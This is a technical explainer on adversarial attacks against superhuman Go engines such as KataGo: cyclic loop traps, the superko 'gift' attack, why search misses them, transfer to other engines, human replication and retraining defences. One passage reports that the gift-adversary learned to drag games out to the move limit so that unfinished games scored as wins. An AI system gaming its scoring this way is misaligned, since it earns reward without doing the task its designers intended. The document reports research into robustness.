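The team therefore tested KataGo without the adversary. Its Go expert picked ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. The team then had KataGo search these positions again with up to 500,000 visits. Some of the moves it chose were inconclusive, mostly strong threats that the opponent has to answer and that delay the outcome without changing it.

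The table also includes a second set of six positions in which the capture came only three moves after KataGo's last chance to win.

| Visits | Ten turning points: correct | Ten turning points: inconclusive | Ten turning points: losing | Six three-move traps: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 (original games) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
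| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

So more search does improve KataGo's judgment, not just its luck against this adversary. The first row is zero because the expert chose positions that KataGo had got wrong. Randomness in the search could explain a correction or two at 5,000 visits, but it can't plausibly explain eight out of ten. However, KataGo needed more than 300 times its original search to get eight positions right, and it was already playing at a superhuman level with the original amount.

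The three-move traps are perhaps the more surprising result. None of the six required KataGo to search many moves ahead, yet it solved none of them with 5,000 visits. The last one it solved was still unsolved at a million visits and took 2.5 million.

The average delay before the adversary's capture rose from 6.36 moves when the victim used 1,600 visits to 8.36 when it used ten million (p = 0.014). Six of the 25 wins sampled at 1,600 visits had a delay of three moves, while no delay in the ten-million-visit sample was shorter than five. Wang and colleagues conclude that the adversary partly makes up for the victim's extra search by setting more complex traps.

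Some of that difference may arise only because a victim with ten million visits escapes the quick traps. This effect appears substantial in the team's own data, since removing just the six three-move traps, about a quarter of the first sample, would raise that sample's average from 6.36 to 7.42 moves and close half of the gap. The team argues, however, that the effect cannot be substantial because the adversary wins about three quarters of its games.

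In the last of these experiments, the team took five positions from randomly chosen games that the finished adversary had won against Latest with a million visits. Each position was again KataGo's last chance to win, but this time the team allowed it a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five. A search of that size would take more than four days per move on high-end consumer hardware, and it uses about a hundred times as many visits as engines typically use in tournaments against each other.

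Five positions are a small sample, and five failures out of five are compatible with a true failure rate of just under half. The positions were also hard ones, since they came from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits. KataGo might never have reached them if it had used a billion visits from the first move. But the experiment does show that some of the adversary's traps defeat any search that people could realistically run today.

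### How a wrong estimate hides the loss

Tree search can correct the value head only if it reaches positions where the mistake is visible. Two passes are enough to reveal it in the passing attack, but in the cyclic attack it may not show until the loop of stones is about to be captured.

In this example with made-up numbers, Black (KataGo) must defend its loop now but is considering a move elsewhere. If Black plays elsewhere, White can capture the loop with two correct moves, whatever Black does in between. KataGo's value head gives Black a 99% chance of winning in every position before the capture. Its policy head treats White's stones inside the loop as dead and gives each of the two correct White moves a probability of 5%.

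When every move from a position seems equally good, the selection formula divides the visits roughly in proportion to the policy head's probabilities. One visit in 20 reaches White's first correct move, and only one in 400 includes both moves and reaches the capture. All the other visits return an estimate of 99%, so the search appears to confirm that playing elsewhere is safe. If White needs four correct moves instead of two, only one visit in 160,000 reaches the capture. Every two moves of extra delay add one more white move to find, so in this example the search needs about 20 times as many visits to discover the loss.

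Finding the capture once is not enough, because the search averages the results of all its visits to a move. If a move has 10,000 visits averaging a 99% chance of winning and every later visit returns 1%, it takes another 10,000 visits for the average to fall to 50%. In practice KataGo abandons the move much sooner, since a drop of a few points is enough to make another move look better. But the replacement is probably just as bad, because there may be dozens of moves that leave the loop undefended, and each keeps its inflated estimate until the search separately finds out why it loses. The move that would save the group does not stand out, and it may even look slightly worse, because KataGo's evaluation also includes the expected score, and defending a group that seems safe gains no points.

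This helps explain how a search of 5,000 visits can miss a three-move trap. If the visits are split evenly among 50 candidate moves, each move gets 100, but the example needs about 400 to reach the capture once.

Leela Zero, another engine of the same type, shows this pattern in ordinary use. According to the forum thread *Exploring LZ's search algorithm* (2020), its search stays narrow and deep as long as the moves its policy head favours turn out well. When they turn out badly, the search widens until it finds something better or has tried every move on the board. A user in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* saw something similar in one of the adversary's games, where KataGo's top move had received only 2.7% of 5,000 visits. Another poster pointed out that an analysis setting, switched off in real games, spreads visits out. The first user reported that with the setting off, every legal move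 still received at least 50 of 10,000 visits. These figures come from a single position.

Other programs that use KataGo's kind of tree search share this difficulty. A chess or Go program that searches every line to a fixed depth will find any forced loss within that depth, but KataGo's kind of search samples the lines that look promising and may miss one. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) calls a position a search trap if a wrong move has just given the opponent a fairly simple way to win, and reports that such traps are common at shallow depths even in chess games between grandmasters. It also defines a "soft" trap, in which the opponent can force a significant advantage instead of an outright win. The capture of a loop fits that description well. Go has too many legal moves for searching every line to be a realistic alternative.

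*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarises the theory of UCT, the standard form of tree search from which KataGo's descends. Given unlimited time, UCT finds the best move, but in the worst case the time it needs grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. The theory therefore allows a search to fail even after a billion visits.

Nguyen and Ramanujan also asked whether more search can make play worse. They built artificial games in which a player in a winning position has one move that always preserves the win, while every other move has a fixed probability of losing it. They estimate that in 40% to 50% of sampled chess positions, more than nine in ten of the alternative moves change the result. They proved that when every alternative loses, UCT can choose worse moves with more search, even if its evaluations are perfect. This happens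 because, deep in the tree, the mix of won and lost positions is almost the same after a good move as after a bad one, so averaging over those positions gives little information about which move was better.

The proof does not carry over directly to KataGo because it requires a search that explores far more evenly than KataGo's normally does. The experiments found the effect in a range of the games tested. Overall, more search clearly helps KataGo against the cyclic attack. In one of the ten replayed positions, though, KataGo found a winning move with 50,000 visits, an inconclusive one with 100,000 and a winning one again with 250,000.

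How well search works depends heavily on what the network already understands. One poster in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* argued that the network doesn't have to be right everywhere, because search can work out the rest once the network has roughly the right idea about a kind of position. In the example above, if the probability of each of the two white moves rose from 5% to 30%, one visit in 11 would reach the capture. Results against a later KataGo network that had trained on loops fit this view. A retrained adversary's win rate fell from 47% when KataGo used 4,096 visits to 17.5% when it used 100,000.

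In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong post about later attacks, one reader suggested that the attacks work by delaying the collapse until it is too far ahead for the network to foresee, while the search explores the crucial moves too little to detect it. Wu replied that this does not fit one of the later attacks, which exploits a blind spot only two or three moves deep. He added that search fixes that weakness more easily than the one involving loops.

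### More search for the adversary

More search helps KataGo, but searching beyond 600 visits does not help the adversary. Wang and colleagues tested the adversary at different visit counts against defended Latest with 4,096 visits, playing about 150 games per setting. The adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits.

They take this as a sign that the strategy does not benefit from looking further ahead. Another likely reason is that the adversary's search had the wrong model of its opponent. Its search uses the policy head's moves to predict KataGo's replies, and a longer line of play depends on more of these predictions. If each prediction were right 90% of the time, a line with six replies would be right only 53% of the time. Extra visits then go into refining plans against replies that KataGo may not make.

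The adversary lost five winning positions through blunders against Latest with a million visits, and these cases support this explanation. Recursive A-MCTS, which simulates the victim's own search, avoided more of the blunders as the simulated victim used more visits.

| Simulated victim's visits | Blunders repaired, out of five |
|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 3 |
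| 10,000 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 5 |

If a given number of simulated visits repaired a blunder, larger numbers did too. If every repair had also turned the loss into a win, the adversary would have won 44 of 50 games with 100 simulated visits and 46 with 100,000, up from 41. That is the best case, because the adversary could still have blundered later. Simulating 100,000 visits is also unrealistic, because an adversary with 600 visits of its own could need 60 million runs of KataGo's network for each move, 60 times as many as KataGo was using.

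The team also tried the idea in complete games, using a weaker adversary to leave room for improvement. This adversary had trained for 503 million steps and used 128 visits a move against a victim with 8,192. Its win rate tended to rise with the number of simulated visits, even when there were far fewer than 8,192. The rise was uneven, as expected with 48 games per setting. Wang and colleagues recommend shallow simulation for future attacks on engines that search deeply, and suggest that using it during training might produce a stronger adversary.

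## Transfer to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other engines

The cyclic-adversary trained only against KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network. To test whether the attack depended on KataGo, Wang and colleagues ran the adversary unchanged against two engines it had never played, which is called zero-shot transfer.

### The zero-shot test

The two opponents were ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, a volunteer project that reproduced DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. Both played with their final networks and with resignation turned off. ELF OpenGo used 80,000 rollouts (its term for visits) per move. It had used the same number in its games against professionals, but with a weaker network. Leela Zero had unlimited time and up to 40,000 visits.

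To check that these settings were superhuman, the team played both engines against Latest with 128 visits, which is about where Latest passes the best human on the team's rating scale. Both engines won most of their games.

| Engine | Search per move | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 40,000 visits | 8 of 132 | 6.1% | about 3–12% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 rollouts | 5 of 142 | 3.5% | about 1–8% |

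The difference between the two engines could easily be chance, but the drop from the adversary's results against KataGo is far too large to be chance. Deep search can't explain the drop either, because the adversary won 82% of its games against KataGo's Latest network with a million visits, 25 times as many as Leela Zero had.

### Why the adversary was at a disadvantage

In this test the adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict replies, so it planned against KataGo rather than the engine it was playing. If, for illustration, KataGo's network predicted half of Leela Zero's moves correctly, a plan that depended on six replies would go as expected one time in 64. The team accepted this because connecting the search to the other engines would have taken a lot of programming.

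Better predictions would have removed only part of the disadvantage, because the adversary's own network had also learned entirely from games against KataGo. Its policy head proposes moves that tend to lure KataGo into mistakes, and its value head estimates the result from how similar positions turned out against KataGo. Tony Wang said he wasn't sure that an accurate model of the new opponents would help.

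Wu thought the win rates were lower mainly because nobody had trained the adversary against these engines. Differences in style could matter too, since an engine may tend to play moves that make loops harder to set up. Wu expected an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo to win consistently, but this was an untested prediction.

### How much a 3.5% win rate shows

Wang and Wu commented on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved*, later retitled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. One commenter had objected that the attack barely worked on Leela Zero and that the result was therefore about one faulty program, not Go engines in general.

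Wang replied that even 3.5% was far too high for a player as weak as the adversary. Under the Elo rating system, a player who wins a share *p* of games against an opponent is behind by

400 × log₁₀((1 − p) / p)

points. For p = 0.035 this gives 400 × log₁₀(27.6), or about 576. Wang started from the top human's rating of 3828 and arrived at roughly 3245, a deficit of about 580 points. That would still be among the world's top 250 players. The same formula puts the adversary about 476 points behind Leela Zero. Both engines are stronger than any human, so an ordinary player with these results would have to be better still. But the adversary loses to Wang, who describes himself as a weak amateur.

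The argument holds even at the low end of the confidence interval for the win rate against ELF OpenGo. The deficit there grows to around 770 points, which would still put an ordinary player near the world's top 500. The adversary's actual rank was around 17 kyu. One of the rating chains in Wang and colleagues' paper places the champion Lee Sedol 2,068 points above GNU Go, a program of about 10 or 11 kyu. With a gap that size, GNU Go would be expected to win less than one game in 100,000, and the adversary is several ranks weaker than GNU Go. Ratings this far apart are unreliable, but the error would have to be enormous to make five wins in 142 games unsurprising.

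Wang also pointed out that the adversary beat both engines by capturing loops. The commenter withdrew the objection and added that research on image classifiers should have suggested the same thing, because attacks made for one network often work on others.

A program that loses 94% of its games against Leela Zero is a weak attack on that engine. The test shows that both engines have the weakness, but it provides little evidence of how easily an opponent who prepared for them could exploit it.

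### Transfer between KataGo's own networks

Attacks can also transfer poorly between versions of the same engine. Wang and colleagues trained one adversary against Latest and another against the older checkpoint 127, and tested each against both. At every search setting they tried, each adversary did better against the network it had trained against, so the one trained against Latest did worse against checkpoint 127, even though that network is weaker.

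The cyclic adversary only partly fits this pattern. The attack that beat Latest also worked well against checkpoint 127, but not against the much weaker checkpoint 39.

Wang and colleagues conclude that different checkpoints have different vulnerabilities. That may be true, but a failed attack doesn't show that the victim would evaluate the critical position correctly. Checkpoint 39 may have survived mostly because it tends to defend when far ahead. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo could have avoided many of the adversary's traps in a similar way, without evaluating loops any more accurately.

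Wu tested this more directly by setting up positions by hand and checking how each engine's network evaluated them. He tried Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent reproduction of AlphaZero's method in Go. All three badly misjudged looped groups, as KataGo did. This test skips the difficult job of getting the engine into the position, so it can find the weakness even in an engine that the adversary rarely beats.

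### A person carrying out the attack

A human attacker can adjust to an unfamiliar engine in a way the adversary can't. Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy without computer help during play. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits a move. KataGo was weaker at this setting than at the ten million visits where the adversary had beaten it, but 100,000 is still hundreds of times more than Latest needs to pass the best human.

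In the game against KataGo, Pelrine placed the inner group in the upper right by move 36. By move 95 he had arranged the position so that filling the gap in the loop was KataGo's best move. KataGo's mistake was therefore failing to protect the loop, rather than forming it. Pelrine had surrounded the loop by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save any of its stones in that part of the board.

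He took more of a risk against Leela Zero, at one point passing up a safe connecting move to keep surrounding the loop. Leela Zero could still have saved itself at move 156 by capturing one of the surrounding groups, but it didn't detect the danger in time and resigned at move 199.

The larger sample comes from games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that someone unconnected with the team ran on KGS. It was the strongest bot there at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games under the server's normal conditions for human players. With so few games, his true win rate could have been as low as 68%, but no human would expect to come near that by playing ordinary Go.

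He then gave the bot three, five and nine handicap stones, and won each time. Wang and colleagues estimate that a human professional with such a head start would win virtually every game against any human or machine.

The handicap made it harder to set up the inner group, because the bot's extra stones surrounded that area from the start. By move 141 Pelrine had loosely encircled the bot's stones. The bot could easily have made a living group inside or captured some important stones, but it did neither and resigned at move 227.

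These games are much stronger evidence of a shared weakness than the adversary's 13 wins. Pelrine had no access to the bot's network and played it only a handful of times, yet he won consistently. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that someone could develop an attack on an open-source system and then use it against a closed one.

The LessWrong poster tells readers, though, that they probably couldn't carry out the attack themselves, and compares Pelrine's level to that of an international master in chess. A person needs solid general skill to make up for not having the adversary's million practice games against KataGo.

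### Sai, FineArt and Golaxy

Evidence for the remaining engines is thinner. Wang and colleagues state that people outside the team have used the cyclic attack successfully against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. Sai is an open-source engine derived from Leela Zero, and FineArt belongs to the Chinese company Tencent. The statement doesn't include the players' names or the number of games, so it shows that the attack can work on these engines but not how often.

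Earlier evidence about FineArt dates from February 2023, when Wang described a video on the Chinese site Bilibili in which KataGo, FineArt and Golaxy, another strong Chinese engine, all misjudge positions with looped groups. He said the team had not confirmed this and was trying to get access to FineArt. He also warned that misjudging a prepared position does not prove that an opponent could reach a similar one from an empty board. The person who posted the video had apparently also beaten KataGo after giving it nine stones, as Pelrine had done.

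| Engine | Cyclic-adversary, unchanged | Misjudges prepared positions | Loses to people using the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 6.1% wins | Yes (Wu) | Yes (Pelrine and others) |
| ELF OpenGo | 3.5% wins | Yes (Wu) | Yes (players not named) |
| MiniGo | – | Yes (Wu) | – |
| Sai | – | – | Yes (players not named) |
| FineArt | – | Yes (Bilibili video) | Yes (players not named) |
| Golaxy | – | Yes (Bilibili video) | – |

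A dash means that neither the paper nor the discussion gives a result. Among the engines that people play seriously, the case is weakest for Golaxy, because the only evidence is its evaluations of positions that someone set up.

These engines are also related to one another. The open-source ones closely follow AlphaZero, with similar networks and self-play training, and Sai inherited much of Leela Zero's design. So the table is good evidence that this family of programs shares a weakness, but we can't tell from it whether a strong engine of a quite different design would have it too.

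### Ke Jie's advice

Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, gave the attack some publicity in an August 2026 livestream. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式：“装弱智”* (2026) reports him saying that people could now beat even the best Go programs by pretending to be stupid. He attributed this to a bug, not to real playing strength. He explained that researchers had set very weak programs against strong ones, and that people then found they could do the same. By his account, they play messy moves, the engine follows along, and its position slowly deteriorates, even if it started with nine extra stones.

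This is recognisably the cyclic attack, including the nine stones, but as instructions it leaves out the key requirement that the attacker's seemingly pointless stones end up around a loop. Messy moves alone do not work, as Wang and colleagues found when their random-move program failed against defended Latest.

Ke also said that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug in 2017. That is plausible, since AlphaGo was the forerunner of all these engines, but DeepMind retired the program after the match, so the claim can't be tested. He did not describe any games of his own against a current engine. His remarks show that top professionals know about the attack, but they are not new evidence that it works on the 2026 version of KataGo, which has had years of training on looped groups.

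### Why Shin Jin-seo's win is a different kind of result

A month earlier, Shin Jin-seo had beaten KataGo two games to one with two handicap stones. Accounts of the match suggest that he played ordinary, solid Go.

He lost the first game on 17 July. He said afterwards that KataGo's unusual third move made everything he had prepared useless and upset him for the rest of the game. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), an article in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, traces the defeat to a slight mistake at move 90. The mistake forced him to try to kill a white group in the centre, and he failed.

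For the second game Shin chose the Flying Dagger opening, on which KataGo had received special training. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he aimed to settle a large part of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up, rather than count on a blunder. He came under heavy pressure in the middle of the game and at one point thought he was losing, but won by 4.5 points.

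In the third game he kept to his plan of avoiding fights and securing territory. He attacked at move 80 and turned his strength at the top and in the centre into points, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a looped group or an attempt at the trick.

Judging by the scores, KataGo outplayed Shin in both of the games he won, but not by enough to overcome the handicap. Two handicap stones are worth about 17 points, and by one estimate Shin began the last game 18.5 points ahead. He won it by 11.5, so KataGo had gained about seven points on him. In the second game it gained around twelve or more. In the adversary's games, by contrast, KataGo builds up a big lead and then loses everything in a single capture.

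KataGo had a short time limit, could not think during Shin's turns, and ran on only four consumer graphics cards. The match therefore roughly measures the gap between the best human and KataGo under those conditions, and the gap favours KataGo. Shin seems to have agreed. 김 (2026), in *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*, quotes him as saying that he had not beaten AI but was convinced he had narrowed the gap. 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) reports that he told another Korean outlet he would like to try again on worse terms.

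Shin needed a two-stone handicap against KataGo, but Pelrine, a far weaker player, gave a KataGo bot nine stones and won. The two engines were years apart and ran under different conditions, but no plausible difference in their strength explains an eleven-stone gap. Pelrine's win, unlike Shin's result, therefore does not fit on the usual scale of playing strength.

A remark in 羊城晚报's coverage of the second game may help explain why professionals hadn't found the attack themselves. The newspaper notes that when an engine leaves an unsettled group undefended, its opponent can be almost certain that it has an answer ready, so strong players avoid the fight. This is sensible against KataGo in nearly every position, but the cyclic attack works in the rare positions where KataGo leaves the group undefended because it has misjudged the group.

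### Are these engines superhuman?

Wang and colleagues call their victim programs superhuman throughout, meaning stronger than the best people in ordinary games. The label is hard to dispute by that standard, and the 2026 match supports it. The LessWrong poster instead used the word to mean that no human can reliably win.

Transfer mattered to the argument because the post's title used a plural. One reader objected that the flaw seemed specific to KataGo, and that supporting the claim would require showing that the attack worked on AlphaGo-style programs in general. Others replied that it had already worked against other programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

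A harder objection is about who deserves credit for the win, since a large computation had found the strategy and the human only carried it out. The poster replied that someone who used a computer to find a flaw in one of Magnus Carlsen's chess openings, and won by exploiting it, would still have beaten Carlsen, as would someone who got the idea from a friend or a book.

The commenter who had raised the objection thought this did not hold in extreme cases. If someone played a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times to find a way to win, it would be doubtful whether that person had beaten him at all. The poster replied that nobody can memorise millions of games, so whatever the computer finds has to be condensed into an idea that a person can understand and apply in new positions, which chess players would call a tactic or a strategy.

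Pelrine's games against three different opponents each took their own course, and he was not replaying a fixed sequence. If he had only followed a list of moves from the machine, the win would be much harder to defend as human skill.

The poster also doubted that Carlsen had any flaw of this kind. A computer might find weaknesses in his play, but presumably only another top grandmaster could exploit them, whereas KataGo loses to players far below its level. This is probably right, but nobody has tested it. Researchers have searched hard for KataGo's worst case, using opponents that could practise against a frozen copy for a million games. No one can do that to a human champion, so the worst case for people is unknown.

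People have one clear advantage here, which is that they can learn from a defeat. Another commenter expected Carlsen to have an answer prepared already, and even a champion caught by surprise would study the loss before the next game. The KataGo networks in these experiments could not learn from their losses, so they lost to the same trick in game after game and would continue to until someone retrained them.

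The two sides hardly disagree on the narrower factual question. Before the attack, people used "superhuman" to mean both that KataGo would beat any human in a normal game and that no human could beat it. The first claim is still true in an even game. Pelrine's results showed that the second, which many people had taken for granted, was false for the engines of early 2023.

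## Attacks on KataGo after it had trained on cyclic positions

Wu began retraining KataGo against the cyclic attack in December 2022, within weeks of the attack's publication. Using the adversary's games as a basis, he wrote positions by hand in which the attack on a looped group was already under way. At first, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from one of these positions. Go players online then found other arrangements of loops that KataGo misjudged, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Wu added them.

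KataGo plays both sides as usual from these positions. If the loop's owner ignores the threat, the other side's search will sometimes find the capture, and training on that result then corrects the value head's judgment that the loop was safe. KataGo's training already used prepared positions for other situations that rarely come up in self-play, such as the Flying Dagger opening. About 14% of its self-play games start from special positions, according to Tseng and colleagues, so the loops were a small addition.

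The original cyclic-adversary's win rate collapsed only after several hundred million training steps. It had won every test game against Latest without search. Against KataGo after the new training, again without search, it won 118 of 2,000 games, and the December 2023 network never lost to it.

This shows that KataGo had learned to beat one particular program, whose training had ended. An attacker can resume that program's training against the new KataGo.

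### Retraining the cyclic-adversary

In 2023, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the cyclic-adversary from its existing weights against KataGo's May 2023 network, which had trained on cyclic positions. After another 1,154.9 V100 GPU-days, it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000. The original adversary had won 72% against Latest at ten million visits, so training on cyclic positions had made KataGo much harder to beat, especially with deep search. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes KataGo's training on these positions as partially successful.

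Tseng and colleagues then attacked the strongest network of December 2023 and another from May 2024. These had received 3.3 and 4.7 times as much cyclic training as the May 2023 network, judging by the number of training rows. The team estimates that both are superhuman even at 64 visits a move.

| Adversary | Victim | New training, GPU-days | Total as share of victim's computation | Win rate at victim's visits |
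|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 fine-tuned adversary | May 2023 | 1,155 | 13% | 47% at 4,096; 17.5% at 100,000 |
| continuous-adversary | December 2023 | 1,098 | 13% | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| gift-adversary | December 2023 | 1,697 | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| big-adversary | May 2024 | 293 | 9% | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |

The shares count all the compute used to train an adversary, including the training of any earlier version it started from. Tseng and colleagues also account for the deeper searches in the volunteers' run, which raises the estimate for Latest from 15,881 to 21,681 GPU-days and lowers the original cyclic-adversary's share from 14% to 10%.

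Continuous-adversary is named for its curriculum. The team began training it in August 2023 against the newest KataGo network at the time, without search. Over the following months, they kept replacing the victim with KataGo's latest release, while KataGo was also being trained to defend itself.

Continuous-adversary builds nearly the same arrangement of stones inside the loop every time, a pattern that Tseng and colleagues call a double cut, whereas the original adversary varied those stones. *Positional adversarial training* describes one game against a victim with 65,536 visits. The adversary staked out a group in the centre, which the victim had loosely surrounded by move 98, and completed the double cut at move 122. The victim could still have escaped at move 210, but the adversary captured the loop seven moves later. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer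 kinds of loop that still worked, so the adversary had to be more precise about which one it built.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from continuous-adversary's games to KataGo's training. These took effect faster than the positions he had added earlier. By May, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%.

The team then trained big-adversary, again starting from the 2023 fine-tuned adversary. This took 293 more GPU-days, about 0.7% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network. The adversary was still improving when the team stopped because games against deep searches had come to require too much compute. Its loops are bigger and more oblong. In a sample game at 65,536 visits, the adversary spent more than 50 moves scattering stones near the future loop before starting to surround it in earnest. The victim made the losing mistake at move 198, when it closed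 the loop itself.

Big-adversary had never trained against the December 2023 network, but it beat that network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for continuous-adversary. Continuous-adversary's long curriculum may have slowed its training, and Tseng and colleagues guess that it also found a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve. If so, its win rate understated how exploitable the December network was. All these tests have this problem, since an adversary's win rate depends on which version of the attack it happens to find.

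Patching a known attack takes very little computation. If 0.3% of KataGo's computation between December 2022 and May 2024 went into games that started from cyclic positions, those games used about 55 GPU-days, far less than it took to train any of these adversaries. But each patch worked mainly against the cyclic positions KataGo had trained on, and the attacker could adapt afterward.

### The gift attack

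Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that doesn't involve loops. They trained an early version of cyclic-adversary, from before it had settled on its final strategy, against the December 2023 network, hoping it would explore more widely. It became gift-adversary, which gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly and so bring a dead group back to life.

Go players call the sequence "sending two, returning one". In this simplified example, White is the victim, the top row is the edge of the board, and x and y mark empty points. The white stones on the right belong to a safe group. The black stones belong to a group that has one eye elsewhere and needs a second.

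```
B x W y W
B B B W W
```

Black cannot make an eye here without help. Playing y is illegal, because the stone would have no liberties and capture nothing, and if Black plays x, White connects at y. So the black group is dead, and White doesn't need to add a move. Suppose White plays x anyway:

1. White now has two connected stones whose only liberty is y.
2. Black plays y and captures both. The new black stone is itself in atari, since its only liberty is the middle point between x and y.
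3. White would like to capture that stone by playing in the middle. This would leave one white stone in the middle and x and y empty, which is exactly the board before White's gift, so superko forbids it.
4. White has to play somewhere else, and Black fills the middle point. Black now encloses x, the group has its second eye, and it lives.

The basic ko rule would have allowed White's recapture, because it only stops a player from undoing the move just made. Positional superko forbids the recapture because it compares the stones on the board and ignores whose turn it is. Even without that rule, White's gift would achieve nothing, because White would capture one stone after losing two and the board would be the same as before, with Black to move.

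White can get around superko by making a threat elsewhere. If Black has to answer it, the exchange adds two stones to the board, so retaking no longer repeats an earlier position. The attacker therefore has to avoid leaving White useful threats.

In a sample game from *Positional adversarial training*, the victim estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and kept making such offers in two parts of the board. At move 263 the adversary formed an eye at the top, so one more offer there would save its whole group. The victim made that offer at move 344, and the adversary captured the two stones and had two eyes after move 347. The victim still seemed to be winning. At move 366 it made the same offer on the left side, which decided the game.

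#### Why KataGo gives the stones away

KataGo had trained with superko rules, and one input to its network marks moves that superko currently forbids. But when KataGo evaluates the gift, the recapture is still two moves away, so that input does not mark it.

Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised. Similar shapes come up fairly often in real games, but usually through a different order of moves, so retaking does not repeat an earlier board and the gift is harmless. The choice of superko rule almost never affects who wins, so a network that ignores it will be right nearly all the time.

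KataGo networks older than the one that lost to gift-adversary probably had the same weakness. Wu checked older networks on positions from the adversary's games and found that they misjudged them too. Gift-adversary still won no games against Latest, even when Latest had only four visits, apparently because it had specialised in steering one particular network into the shape. The cyclic-adversary similarly had trouble with Leela Zero, although Leela Zero misjudged loops.

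#### Deeper search

Gift-adversary won 91% of its games when the victim used 512 visits, but its win rate dropped sharply above about 1,024 visits. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so a moderate search can find it.

Pelrine, who tried the attack by hand, suspects that it also works only if KataGo searches the gift enough to prefer it to other moves, but not enough to find what follows. If there are valuable points elsewhere, KataGo will play those instead. If there are none, its search predicts that the opponent will accept the gift, and so quickly finds the disastrous result. In the cyclic attack, the attacker benefits when KataGo searches less around the loop, and can counter a deeper search by setting a slower trap. No slower version of the gift attack is known.

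The adversary had 600 visits and the victim 512, so Tseng and colleagues tested whether the adversary was winning by searching more. They kept the victim at 512 visits and reduced the search of gift-adversary and two later adversaries that also work best against shallow searches. At 64 visits the three still won between 55% and 91% of their games. Without any search, playing only the network's first choice, they won between 13% and 29%, so these weak networks were clearly not beating a superhuman engine through calculation.

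#### A detour during training

Gift-adversary took more new training than any other attack on KataGo's official networks, partly because it first learned to prolong games with long ko fights until they reached the move limit. The limit in training was 900 moves on a full-size board, and the program scored an unfinished game by the stones on the board at that point. The adversary presumably prolonged games because a position that would be lost with further play could still count as a win.

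The team changed the scoring so that the adversary lost every game that reached the limit, and the share of games reaching it fell from 59% to 22%. They then penalized reaching the limit more than the heaviest possible ordinary defeat, and the share fell to zero. An adversary rewarded only for winning can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring as well as flaws in its opponent.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from gift-adversary's games to KataGo's training. The adversary then lost all of its roughly 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. No one has reported training a new version of this attack against that network, so it is unclear whether KataGo learned the general point about superko or only the shapes in those games.

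### Copying the new attacks by hand

Pelrine studied the games and then beat the December 2023 network with each of the three attacks, without computer help during play. The results give some idea of how much each attack depends on understanding versus precise tuning to the victim.

| Attack | Most visits at which Pelrine won | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | No search | Several failures at 256 and 512 visits |
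| continuous-adversary's loop | 512 | More than 20 attempts |
| big-adversary's loop | 4,096 | Won on the third attempt |

Pelrine found the gift shapes easy to set up. In the game he won, he prepared three places where KataGo could revive a dead group, and it did so in two of them. When KataGo used more visits, he could still build the shapes, but it never gave away the stones.

Continuous-adversary was the hardest to copy. Even with the distinctive inner shape in place, KataGo kept defending in time. Pelrine finally won by hiding the last threat behind a different one. His move 277 threatened to cut off a tail of stones from the loop, which was valuable in itself, and also removed one of the loop's liberties. KataGo let him capture the tail. It could still have saved the loop by capturing part of the group inside it, but it played elsewhere. KataGo makes the same mistake in that position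 when given 4,096 visits. The adversary doesn't seem to use this trick, so it may rely on weaknesses that only a program with access to KataGo's network can find.

Big-adversary's attack did not require this trick. The main difficulty was making the inner group large without letting KataGo invade it or connect the loop to safety. Pelrine also kept plenty of liberties on his surrounding groups, so that KataGo would have to detect the danger early. KataGo's last chance came at move 232, when it could have forced a seki between the loop and one of those groups and then captured another without hurry. It did not, and it resigned after Pelrine captured the loop at move 253.

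Humans could therefore still carry out the attack after KataGo had trained on cyclic positions for a year. The training had probably made the attack harder, since 4,096 visits is far below the 100,000 at which Pelrine beat an earlier KataGo, though he thinks his latest method would also work at higher settings.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's official training has many purposes, and Wu gave loops only a small part of it. Tseng and colleagues wanted to see what happens when the defence matters more than general playing strength, and when it includes attacks that nobody has found yet. They set up an arms race:

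1. Start with Latest as the victim and the original cyclic-adversary as the attacker.
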